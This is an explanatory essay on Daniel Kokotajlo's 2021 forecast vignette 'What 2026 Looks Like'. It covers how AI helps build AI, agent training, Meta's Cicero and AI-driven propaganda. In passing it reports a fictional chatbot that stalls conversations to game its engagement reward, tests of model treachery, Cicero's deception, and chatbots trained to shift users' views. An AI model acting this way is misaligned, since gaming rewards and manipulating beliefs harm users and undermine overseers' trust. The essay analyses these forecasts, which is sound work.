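# AI's role inside AI developers in the 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like"

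## The 2021 story, its author and its method

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a short history of the future, on the online forum LessWrong. For each year from 2022 to 2026, it describes what AI systems can do, what they cost, who uses them and how they change politics. Kokotajlo called this kind of story a vignette. Most of it is about chatbots, AI assistants and online propaganda. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, appear mainly as the makers of these products. Little of the vignette is about AI doing the developers' own work.

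That work has since become central to AI forecasting. An AI developer employs people to write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If its models can take over part of this, better AI speeds up the making of better AI, and progress depends less and less on how many good researchers a company can hire. The vignette stops before any developer hands its research over to its models. Kokotajlo and several co-authors later described such a handover at length in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025.

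### Kokotajlo and the Vignettes Workshop

Kokotajlo was a philosophy PhD student before he joined AI Impacts, which researches how AI may develop. He then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to prevent large-scale suffering from new technology. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. TIME reported that he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left, although about $2 million in equity was at stake. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded it to produce the promised sequel to the vignette.

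He wrote the vignette for an online workshop that he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June 2021. His announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), proposed that participants write plausible future histories of the world, read each other's, criticise the implausible parts, revise and repeat. As examples of criticism, he asked whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point, and why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, because the aim was to write down whatever they believed and improve it. The LessWrong copy of the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, states that the Center on Long-Term Risk supported the work.

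The workshop was part of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), whose page, posted that October, describes a cycle of drafting, asking for comments on realism and revising "until realism critiques subside". The group wanted to check whether abstract views about AI, especially hypothesised extinction scenarios and proposed safe ones, had any plausible concrete version. It also wanted many stories, so that people thinking about the future would not rely on the one or two that came to mind most easily, but it admitted that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection. AI Impacts added the drafts to a larger collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which also included novels and films. Readers could usually comment on the drafts' departures from realism.

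Kokotajlo's aim was narrower than the project's. He wrote a single trajectory, as realistic as he could make it, and said he knew of no other that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. The original title included "Daniel's median future" in brackets, which he later removed.

### Writing forward, one year at a time

The author first wrote an account of what happens in 2022, then took it as given and asked what 2023 would be like after such a 2022. After writing 2023, the author took both years as given and went on to 2024.

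The account of computer chips shows how each year in the story follows from the one before. In the story's 2023, training the largest models uses a significant fraction of the output of Nvidia and other chipmakers. By 2024 the industry has had time to build new factories, so the shortage begins to ease. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful, demand jumps again, and a new shortage begins because factories take years to build. This method also carries errors forward. In an interview with Clara Collier, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast new factories would open. The real shortage did not ease in 2024, so the story's 2025 and 2026 build on an inaccurate chip forecast.

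In the language of probability, the author is estimating a chain of conditional chances. The chance that the whole story comes true is

P(2022) × P(2023, given 2022) × P(2024, given 2022 and 2023) × …

and so on to 2026. Suppose, generously, that each of the five years had an even chance of going as written once the earlier ones had. The whole story would then have a chance of one in 32, about 3%. Since each year contains dozens of separate claims, the true figure was far lower, and Kokotajlo never pretended otherwise. He told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that he regards such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting with dates and probabilities. The fair way to mark the vignette is therefore claim by claim.

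In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing such a story. Writing out a concrete case can show the author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Most serious discussion of AI was abstract, about GDP growth or about whether one AI project or many would lead during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most authors of stories also begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point.

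There was also some demand for a more detailed story. People had found the "tales of doom" by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano helpful, but those stories contained hardly any dates, durations or numbers. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had asked for someone to write a trajectory that stated world GDP in every year until an "insane intelligence explosion". He did not know how to write even one consistent story of that kind unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

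The first of these reasons has the best evidence. The vignette ends with a long passage on what chatbots will come to say about their own feelings, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought of the question only when he reached that point in the writing. The forward method turns up questions that are missing from a list drawn up in advance, though the author may still pass over the most important of them.

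How far the method frees a story from its ending is less clear. Kokotajlo started from existing trends, though he did not pick a final scene and work back from it. One of these trends was a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of how quickly the cost of training a large model would fall, which he adjusted to run about 50% faster in the near term. In a later review beneath *What 2026 looks like*, he described the underlying trends and models as a skeleton and the story as flesh on those bones. A trend line that runs past 2026 already contains much of what happens next. The yearly step may also influence the story. One commenter on the post suggested that an author who has to fill every year with events might tell nearly the same story in two-year steps, spread over twice the time.

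Kokotajlo wrote that he had to make many things up, and that asking at each point what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Several times he kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better and had to move on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. He wrote that anyone who later held that against his judgment should produce a vignette of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable demand of someone offering a rival story, but less reasonable as an answer to a critic who gave a few probabilities in 2021 and got them right.

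He posted the first five years, through 2026, to get comments that would help him write 2027 and beyond, but the continuation never appeared. He had intended to keep writing "until the story reaches singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." The singularity is the point at which AI drives change too fast for people to foresee.

### What AI could do in August 2021

The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It produced a likely continuation of the text it was given, and with a well-chosen opening it could answer questions or write passable prose. ChatGPT was more than a year away. The vignette's entry for 2022 opens with the statement that GPT-3 is finally obsolete.

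A newer system mattered more for the work of AI developers. In July 2021, a month before the vignette, Chen, Tworek and colleagues presented OpenAI's Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Codex was a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. To test Codex, the researchers wrote a set of 164 small programming problems called HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests check whether the result works.

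Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2% of them. The single-attempt figure is the better guide to everyday use, because an engineer using an autocomplete tool sees one suggestion and has no finished set of tests to pick a working answer out of a hundred.

Chen and colleagues' model had severe limits. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computing course to beat it. They also tested it on artificial problems that chained simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then deleting every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, five more steps would cut it at least thirtyfold. A person who can chain two steps can generally chain seven, and research code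 involves far longer chains.

OpenAI's researchers briefly considered whether Codex might speed up AI development itself. In a couple of sentences in an appendix on security, among possible routes to misuse, they wrote that Codex could potentially accelerate some machine-learning work and was "somewhat effective" at producing routine machine-learning code similar to code in its training data. A leading developer had therefore already published the idea, as a side effect of a coding tool, when Kokotajlo posted his story.

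### Degrees of involvement, and the feedback loop

"AI helps to build AI" can describe a spell-checker in a researcher's word processor or a company whose research runs without researchers. Four degrees of involvement separate the cases that matter here:

- *A tool for single tasks.* AI does one bounded job, such as sorting training data. People decide when to use it and what to do with the result.
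- *An assistant to engineers.* AI works beside a person through the day, suggesting lines of code, drafting functions and explaining errors. The engineer still puts the program together and approves each piece. Copilot was an early and weak example.
- *Agents doing most of the coding.* An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. It takes a request in ordinary words, then writes, runs and repairs the code. People choose the tasks, check the work and decide which experiments are worth running.
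- *The research handover.* The developer's own models do nearly all its AI research, including the choice of experiments and the reading of results. People mainly set goals and watch.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a finer scale, with six levels from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and discusses the execution of research work under a separate heading. Execution includes writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and providing feedback during training on which of a model's answers were good. A company could hand all of that over to AI and still have its staff decide what to investigate. Moving from agents that do the coding to a research handover mostly means giving up that decision.

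The degrees describe who does the work. The research speed-up is a separate measure of how many times faster AI research proceeds with AI help than with people alone. AI 2027 calls it the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a research speed-up of 1.5, research that would take people alone a year takes a developer 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months.

A large gain in coding speed can speed up research only a little. Chen and colleagues pointed out that, besides writing code, engineers confer with colleagues, write design specifications and upgrade old systems. Suppose coding takes a third of a research project's time. If AI doubles coding speed, coding takes a sixth of the original time and the whole project takes five sixths, which is a speed-up of 1.2 times. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the other two thirds of the work remains, which limits the speed-up to 1.5 times. A larger speed-up requires AI to take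 over some of the work that is not coding.

The feedback loop comes from repeating this calculation for each new model. A better model does more of the research, the research goes faster, the next model arrives sooner, and that model can do even more. Suppose each generation of models would take twelve months if people did all the research, and the speed-up from AI is 1 during the first generation, 1.5 during the second and 3 during the third. The three generations then take twelve, eight and four months, for a total of two years instead of three.

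Whether the loop speeds up in this way depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. If the second generation would take human researchers alone eighteen months instead of twelve, a speed-up of 1.5 brings it back to twelve months, and an outsider would see no acceleration. Computing power also limits the pace, because an experiment that needs a developer's chips for three weeks takes three weeks whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

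A test like HumanEval can't measure any of these quantities, because it measured what Codex could do and not how much of OpenAI's work it did. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues made a similar point about capability benchmarks in general, which supplied most of the available data but may not reflect how far automation has actually gone inside a company. They proposed tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital. They also wanted to know whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates.

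## What AI does for its developers in the story, and how its agents work

AI helps to make or study AI in about half a dozen passages of *What 2026 looks like*, most of them a sentence or two long. In most of these, it is at most a tool for single tasks. It becomes an assistant to engineers only in 2026, and only by implication. Kokotajlo wrote much more about how the agents of 2025 and 2026 work. He expected developers to train them on games, but developers actually trained them on mathematics, web research and coding, which is a large part of a developer's own work.

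### AI's help, year by year

In the story's 2022, programmers build the first bureaucracies, Kokotajlo's word for programs that combine many calls to language models into one larger system. The programmers hope these will grow into a general assistant with many separate skills. A "smart buyer" skill would compare prices for a USB stick and order one, and a "web dev" skill would build a personal website of the kind professors have, from files the customer supplies. The web dev skill is the only explicit mention of AI writing software in the story's five years, and it is still a hope, since Kokotajlo adds that the programs of 2022 aren't very useful yet. None of the yearly entries mention Codex. If the web dev skill worked and a developer's engineers used it, it would count as an assistant or even a simple agent, but the imagined customer is someone who wants a home page.

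The same passage contains a weak version of the feedback loop. Part of the hope is that a working assistant would generate a lot of data, which its makers could use to train better models. Better models would then attract more users and produce more data. But the users supply this data just by using the product, and no AI does any of the research, even as a tool for single tasks.

In 2023 the AI safety community starts a big project to automate interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. Part of this work was looking at pictures of what made individual artificial neurons respond. Kokotajlo thought an AI might manage it, and that this would be very useful because the work is boring and takes many hours. Such a system would be a tool for a single task. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether the safety researchers running the project work for an AI developer, or whether it succeeds.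 It is the first research job that anyone in the story tries to hand to AI, and its purpose is to help people understand models rather than to make models more capable.

In the 2024 entry, the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs, yet hardware keeps improving, partly because AI now helps to design it. Chip design needs less human talent and time, so new firms can enter the business more easily. Kokotajlo called the overall effect "small but growing". The AI here is again a tool for single tasks, used by chip designers. This is also the only passage in which AI's work feeds back into AI progress. Models help to design chips, better chips make training cheaper, and cheaper training gives better models. In the 2026 interview, Collier put it to Kokotajlo that he had overestimated AI's effect on chip design. He agreed, but added that his predictions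 contained too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

The clearest evidence of who does the developers' research comes in 2025, when companies employ human experts to design better bureaucracies, the fashionable work that year. Kokotajlo joked that they work by grad-student descent, a pun on gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network through many small automatic corrections. In the human version, junior researchers try one variation after another and keep whatever works. This work would suit an AI well because it is repetitive and each result is easy to measure, but in the story people do all of it.

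Safety researchers ask the models whether they are aligned, meaning whether their goals match what people intend, and whether larger versions would kill everyone. They also set up situations in which treachery could seem to benefit a model. The results are confusing, because a slightly different situation can produce the opposite behaviour. Someone has reported at least one good idea about alignment from an AI, but it was probably luck, and the AIs' other ideas are mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage". At least one popular LessWrong post turns out to have been written mostly by an AI, though a person had picked it out from weaker attempts. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think this last prediction had come true.

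Oddly, people in the story try the models as research colleagues, the most demanding role, before anyone has used them as ordinary programmers. OpenAI had begun with programming, building a model that could write short functions and not much else.

By 2026 AI assistants finally work for "various serious economic tasks", and Kokotajlo writes that people are successfully doing all the things they dreamed of doing with GPT-3 in 2021. Those things included web development, so assistants that write code presumably exist, and it would be strange if the companies that make them did not use them. AI would then be assisting the developers' engineers, or perhaps doing some of the coding as agents, though Kokotajlo doesn't mention this. For both 2024 and 2026, he asks whether AI has sped up economic growth and answers that no effect is visible, but he never asks whether it has sped up AI research. The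 only acceleration he credits to AI in 2026, and only tentatively, is in political polarisation, censorship and propaganda.

The developers also correct their models by hand until the end of the story. In 2024 they reward a chatbot for long conversations, notice that it is stalling to keep users talking, and write a better reward. In 2026 a chatbot says something offensive, users share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training data and the reward, but the same thing happens again. Kokotajlo doesn't indicate that an AI finds these faults or proposes the fixes.

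### Where the story's progress comes from

Since AI does so little of the research, the models must improve for other reasons, and until 2023 they improve mainly by getting larger. The largest models in 2023 have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and each takes a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024 companies stop building much larger models and refine the ones they have. From then on, progress comes from cheaper training and from letting models work for longer before they answer.

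Kokotajlo gives figures for the first of these. By 2025, training a giant model takes a tenth of the compute, or computing work, that it took in 2020. Each unit of compute also costs a tenth as much. The two savings multiply, so for a training run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020:

$1 billion × 1/10 × 1/10 = $10 million

If costs fall a hundredfold over five years, they fall by a factor of 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, each year. Each tenfold saving alone cuts costs by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which halves them every year and a half.

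These trends came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when developers would be able to afford the compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Kokotajlo assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster than Cotra expected and that companies would spend a bit less. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's assumptions beside those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, so readers can check the 50% figure.

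| | Price of compute halves every | Compute needed halves every | Cost in 2025 of a $1 billion run from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.5 years | 2 to 3.5 years | $44 million to $93 million |
| The vignette | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | $10 million |

At the faster of Cotra's rates, the cost halves 4.5 times in five years. In the vignette it halves about 6.6 times, which is 48% more and very close to what Kokotajlo said he had done. Compared with Cotra's slower rate, the vignette's costs fall almost twice as fast. The comparison is rough because Cotra's figures describe the years from 2025 to 2100.

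Kokotajlo's forecast of training costs did well. Cotra had assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025. The experienced forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost only $35 million by the end of 2024, and Hadshar noted in 2023 that actual costs had already passed that figure. Kokotajlo, writing a year before the tournament, predicted hundreds of millions, which was between the two.

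Neither of Kokotajlo's tenfold savings includes a separate contribution from AI labour. He attributed the saving in compute to "fancy active learning and data curation techniques". In active learning, the model being trained helps select the examples it would learn most from, so AI takes part in a narrow sense. But people devise the procedure and decide when to use it, and he doesn't suggest that an AI invented any of the new techniques.

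Cotra's forecast did not account for such a suggestion either. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage on algorithmic progress, the part of the forecast on which Cotra had spent the least time. The passage relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the best image-recognition network of 2019 could match a well-known network from 2012 with about 44 times less training compute, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition, whereas nobody yet had a transformative model to make more efficient. Human researchers had produced the trend from 2012 to 2019, so extending it into the future assumed that research would continue at roughly the pace people could manage.

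In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that added a term for AI that improves AI, which moved the median date for human-level general AI from 2053 to 2043. The term would have made much less difference to a story that ends in 2026, when AI in either model would only just have started to do useful research.

The larger error in the vignette's calculation, which is unrelated to AI labour, is that it underestimates algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year between 2020 and 2025. Cotra had expected a factor of about 1.3 and Kokotajlo about 1.6. Over five years, a factor of 1.6 a year gives the vignette's tenfold saving, while a factor of 3 gives a saving of more than two hundredfold. Cotra's forecast for the price of compute was close, so Kokotajlo probably overestimated how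 fast the price would fall, but that error was much smaller.

Astral Codex Ten also judged that AI's improvement of AI had barely begun to have an effect, so human researchers, with more money and more chips, must account for most of the unexpected gain. Kokotajlo's decision to leave out AI labour was therefore a fair description of the period, even though his figure was far too low. The gap also shows that falling training costs are poor evidence of automation, because an outsider cannot tell researchers who find good ideas quickly from researchers who have a great deal of help from AI.

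The second source of progress, running models for longer, becomes fashionable in the story's 2025, when making models bigger "is not what's cool anymore". What happened in reality was similar. Astral Codex Ten dates a jump in the length of tasks that AI could do to around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computing while answering. Kokotajlo's organisation, AI Futures Project, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain because companies publish so little about their training.

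### From a snap judgment to an agent

A language model works by forward passes. In each pass, the text goes once through the layers of the network, which predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A pass takes about the same amount of calculation whether the question is easy or hard, so the model can't use extra running time within a single pass. Kokotajlo compared a forward pass to a snap judgment that draws on a lot of experience but involves no reasoning. An AI limited to single passes could react but couldn't carry out a plan.

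The simplest remedy is to let the model write notes to itself. Each pass adds to the text that the next pass reads. On the chained string problems that Codex did so poorly on, a model with notes can write out the result of the first step and work from that, so no single pass has to handle the whole chain. By 2026 people called such notes a chain of thought, and Kokotajlo told Collier that this was essentially what he had meant.

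In the story's 2024, the notes work less well than people had hoped. The AI gets distracted, and its text wanders off in a silly direction and ends in gibberish. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If a model has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of still being on course after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A long task therefore requires either very reliable steps or the ability to notice a mistake and go back.

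A more elaborate remedy is a bureaucracy, which divides the work among many calls to the model. Kokotajlo described the design in an earlier essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, about what people could have built by 2020 if computers had been a trillion times faster. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) In one example, a fact-checker, the first function splits an article into paragraphs, the next picks out the factual claims, another writes a web search for each claim, and the last compares the results with the claim. A program that writes articles can call the fact-checker as one of its steps, much as one office sends its papers to another for approval. Each call to the model answers a small question and needs no information about the rest of the work.

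The essay gives AI a far larger part in its own development than the vignette does. Its imaginary GPT-7 can call a function that copies GPT-7 and fine-tunes the copy (trains it further on selected data). It can also write new functions. In the most ambitious version, the bureaucracy runs continuously, makes and carries out plans, and turns what it learns into notes for later use and data for further training. The developers then create 50,000 different bureaucracies, keep the ones that perform best, produce variations on them, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. People supply the first library of functions, and automatic search does most of the designing after that.

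Kokotajlo had already imagined AI that improves AI when he wrote the vignette, but in the vignette human experts look for better bureaucracies by trial and error. The computation required is one likely reason for the difference. The evolutionary search in the essay would use about 10^35 arithmetic operations, two billion times as many as the largest training run in the vignette's 2024, which uses about 5 × 10^25. A search that tries billions of designs at random needs an enormous computer, whereas a researcher with good judgment may need to try only a few dozen. Neither the essay nor the vignette includes an AI that could stand in for that researcher.

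The language model in a hand-built bureaucracy has not been trained for its particular role in the system. In the story, developers improve on this in 2025 by training the whole system together with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. They combine a giant model already trained on text and images with other trainable components, and train them all together on a task. The part that makes plans can then learn which plans the other parts can carry out.

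The task is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, form alliances, and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any player can break a promise. The game suited Kokotajlo's purpose because players need both language and strategy, and every game ends with a clear result. A system that plays only against other AIs may learn habits that fail against people. To avoid this, the developers in the story build an attractive website, and a million people come to play.

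The earlier essay also described training on games, using an imaginary system called OmegaStar. Kokotajlo imagined AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on the 30,000 games in an online shop's catalogue. OmegaStar also learned to predict the text of the entire internet, and it talked to billions of people through a chatbot. The essay mentioned in passing that OmegaStar could take GPT-7's place inside a bureaucracy. The vignette's agents look like an affordable version of OmegaStar's combination of game-playing and language. By 2026 bigger models train for longer on more games, and the public can download a companion that plays a set of video games and chats about them, with new games added every month.

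The step from games to office work is the weakest in the story. Kokotajlo wrote that the "same technology" makes AI assistants work for serious economic tasks, which could mean that the skills a system learned from games carry over to other work. That would be remarkable, since playing Diplomacy teaches bargaining and planning but not how to find errors in a spreadsheet. It could also mean that developers apply the same training method directly to office tasks. They would then need many tasks that a computer can score as reliably as it scores a game, and Kokotajlo doesn't explain where these would come from.

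### Cicero reaches the milestone by another route

An AI reached the Diplomacy milestone three years before Kokotajlo's date. Meta announced on 22 November 2022 that its system Cicero was the first AI to play the game at a human level. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October. It sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

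Cicero has two main parts. A strategy engine uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players will do and choose a plan. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. As the LessWrong post *human level full press diplomacy some bare facts* explains, Meta's researchers started with a fairly small model of 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 40,000 games between people. They used a program to label each message in those games with the action the sender was planning. During play, the strategy engine supplies the same kind of label, and the language model writes a message to match it. Filters then remove messages that contain mistakes.

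Cicero's design resembles a bureaucracy with learned parts, but it lacks generality, the feature that mattered most in the vignette. Kokotajlo had imagined a giant general model that learned to act by playing Diplomacy. Cicero's strategy engine is specific to the game, and its language model mainly puts the engine's decisions into words. Giving Cicero a different job would require rebuilding much of it. Kokotajlo made the same point in his later review of the story, writing that Diplomacy AI had come faster than he expected but in a less general form.

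Later research has also cast doubt on how much conversation contributed to Cicero's score, which was more than twice the human average. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran games between people and Cicero and asked the players to mark any messages that seemed deceptive. According to the summary in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. Game-playing AI was already strong at strategy, but the vignette's forecast depended on progress in using language to get things done.

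Kokotajlo also told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched human players only while they did not know it was an AI. As he remembered it, its makers kept it anonymous because they feared that people who knew could trick it into giving up its resources. The published account confirms only one part of this, that Cicero played the 40 games anonymously. If Kokotajlo was right, Cicero also fell short of the system in the story, which learns from games against a very large number of people and would encounter every trick they could think of.

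By August 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy* offered a framework that let any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without being trained for it. Playing the game is a lower bar than playing it expertly. But these models were general first and played Diplomacy afterwards, the opposite of the order Kokotajlo had expected.

### How developers really trained their agents

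In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said he had forecast a merger of language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which learned by reinforcement. He thought he had been right about the merger but "totally wrong" about the games. Developers had instead built training environments from mathematics problems, coding problems and web research.

Training in a coding environment keeps much of the story's mechanism. The model receives a faulty program and a set of automatic tests. It reads the code, writes notes, tries a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. If the tests pass, the model earns a reward, and training strengthens the whole chain of steps that led there. A mathematics problem with a known answer works in much the same way. Like Diplomacy, each task has a clear result at the end of a long series of actions. But the model is now practising work that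 people already pay for, so much less depends on skills carrying over from games.

Kokotajlo came to think that games had also been a poor commercial bet. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a language model has to process a huge number of images to play one, which is very expensive. Revenue would be small, because few customers would pay OpenAI much more for a ChatGPT that could join them in Minecraft. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. He had already changed his mind by February 2025. In the comments on *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which graded the story's first three years, a reader asked what he would most like to change in his entries for 2025 and 2026. He replied that he would mainly put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a way of training.

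General models did learn to play long video games, though late, and they did so through general ability rather than special training. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a set of scored predictions, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The prediction these results overturned had ruled out fine-tuning for the purpose and allowed only a simple, general program to connect the model to the game.

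### Games, code and the first users

The training tasks may help explain why the story's developers use AI so little in their own work. Kokotajlo did not draw this inference, but it follows naturally from his correction. The first people to use an agent trained on code will be the developer's own staff, while an agent trained on games will be used first by the public.

The case for it rests on new agents being most reliable at tasks that resemble their training. An agent trained on Diplomacy and video games is best suited to play, and the first products in the story are an online game and a gaming companion. A company like OpenAI has little use for either in its research, but it employs many people to write code. Those people can try an unfinished agent months before its release, tolerate its quirks, and test the code it writes.

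Ease of checking matters a good deal to what AI can do for its developers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on software projects that would take a person years or even decades, provided they are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. Parts of AI development fit this description well. If an engineer wants a training program to run faster without changing its results, timing the program and running a few tests is enough to judge the work.

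The history of Codex counts against a strict version of the inference. Outside programmers could use it through GitHub Copilot at about the time OpenAI published its first results, so staff had at most a short head start. Web research, another of the real training tasks, is at least as useful to the public as to a developer. AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, begins its description of the first agents of mid-2025 with products advertised as personal assistants, which could order a burrito or add up a month's spending in a spreadsheet. Training on code makes an agent useful to a developer's staff early on, but it doesn't prevent other people from using the agent too.

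A more serious difficulty is that agents eventually move beyond their training. The Pokémon results show that a capable general model can do well at a task nobody trained it for. If the story's agents had become general in the same way, by 2026 they could have both played games and written code. Kokotajlo evidently thought they had become general, since he described them doing lucrative work across the economy.

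The inference therefore fits the story's 2025 much better than its 2026. In 2025 the best agent is a Diplomacy player, similar agents produce worthless research ideas, and developers have little reason to use any of them for research. If the agents had been trained on code, every improvement would have made them better at one of the developers' main jobs, but because they were trained on games, the developers had to wait for their skill to spread to other tasks. By the end of the story it has spread to all sorts of paid work, so the choice of games can no longer explain why Kokotajlo shows no agents doing such work inside the companies that build them.

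## Why the story's main danger is propaganda

The serious harm in the vignette comes from people who use AI models to change other people's minds. No AI in the story's 2024 deceives people in any clever way. By 2026, this propaganda has damaged Western politics so badly that governments can hardly act. The AI developers supply the best of these models, and the political fight over what chatbots say eventually affects the developers' own work.

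### How AI changes opinions in the story

The cheapest method is astroturfing, in which fake accounts pose as ordinary citizens to make something look popular. In the 2024 entry of *What 2026 looks like*, Russia and others keep spending more on online propaganda, and language models let them produce much more of it cheaply. Kokotajlo wrote that most of America got its news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, where AI-assisted astroturfing boosted much of the political content. Katja Grace said this was probably an exaggeration, because many Americans over forty rely on television, radio and print. Kokotajlo added her correction to the text.

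A more sophisticated method grows out of A/B testing, in which a website shows different headlines to different readers and keeps whichever gets more clicks. Publishers in the story also test opening paragraphs, and they fine-tune a language model on the results so that it writes better candidates for the next round. Some then poll people at random and train the model to produce content that moves readers, on average, towards a chosen opinion. The first major use of this method, in 2022, is to reduce vaccine hesitancy, and political campaigns use it a lot before the 2024 election. The training resembles that of the story's Diplomacy player, except that the score measures how much someone's beliefs change.

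Censorship also becomes a kind of persuasion. Neural networks scan posts and memes for hate speech and a growing list of other things. Then the companies base part of the newsfeed algorithm's reward on lowering the chance that a user will write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. The algorithm can do this only by changing what people read, and so what they want to say.

Chatbots of the 2010s dodged controversial topics or gave canned answers, which bored even the users who agreed with them. By 2024 in the story, companies train them to respond more naturally and reward them partly for convincing users to hold "better views". The companies think they are improving public debate, so the danger in the West doesn't depend on bad intentions. The Chinese government uses the same technology more eagerly. Pleased with its progress in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, it privately brings forward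 the date when it expects to be able to annex Taiwan safely.

### An internet in four territories

By 2026 in the story, propaganda has improved surprisingly fast, and regulation is patchy. A law might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or Facebook but not the *New York Times*, and enforcement is often poor. People look back on 2021 as a golden age of open debate.

Kokotajlo expected the many small "filter bubbles" of the 2010s to merge into a few very large ones. Large ideologies have always spread more easily than small ones, but AI adds an economic reason. The networks that censor and persuade are expensive and take expertise to build, so startups and small businesses use Google's models and accept their slant. In the story, the Mormons build a rival set of services called the Christian Coalition, with its own email, social network, payment system and news. It is short of money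 and technical talent, and its propaganda is years out of date because it runs on smaller, older models tuned on less data.

The internet splits into four territories. The Western left controls one, the Western right controls another that is generally less advanced, and the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin control one each. Most people stay in one territory and adopt the opinions promoted there, usually without noticing any pressure. Politicians come from the same environment, which leaves the governments of the United States and many other Western countries "gears-locked". People in the story call it a miracle that America isn't already in a civil war.

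### The argument from 2020

Kokotajlo had worked out much of this less than nine months before he wrote the vignette. In *Persuasion Tools*, dated 20 November 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) considered whether there could be an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the future against human wishes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, could do most of the intellectual work that people do. He later regretted this part of the title, because in the cases he had in mind the goals and plans still belong to people.

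The full text, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, describes six kinds of tool. Analysers test and target messages, feeders choose what people read, and chatbots talk to them. These three reappear in the vignette. Coaches advise a human persuader during a conversation, and drugs make the target more suggestible. The last kind, the Imperius Curse, is an input that makes its target switch sides. Kokotajlo named it after the mind-control spell in *Harry Potter* and expected it to work on AIs but not on people, because an attacker who steals a copy of an AI can experiment on it until something works.

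He first argues that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence. Most of the tools already existed in weak form, and progress in language models was likely to improve them well before anyone built AGI. A system with access to millions of conversations gets enough attempts to perfect a complicated strategy on one type of person, which no human persuader does. Language models had also made it easy to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology, and developers can train a system towards anything they can measure.

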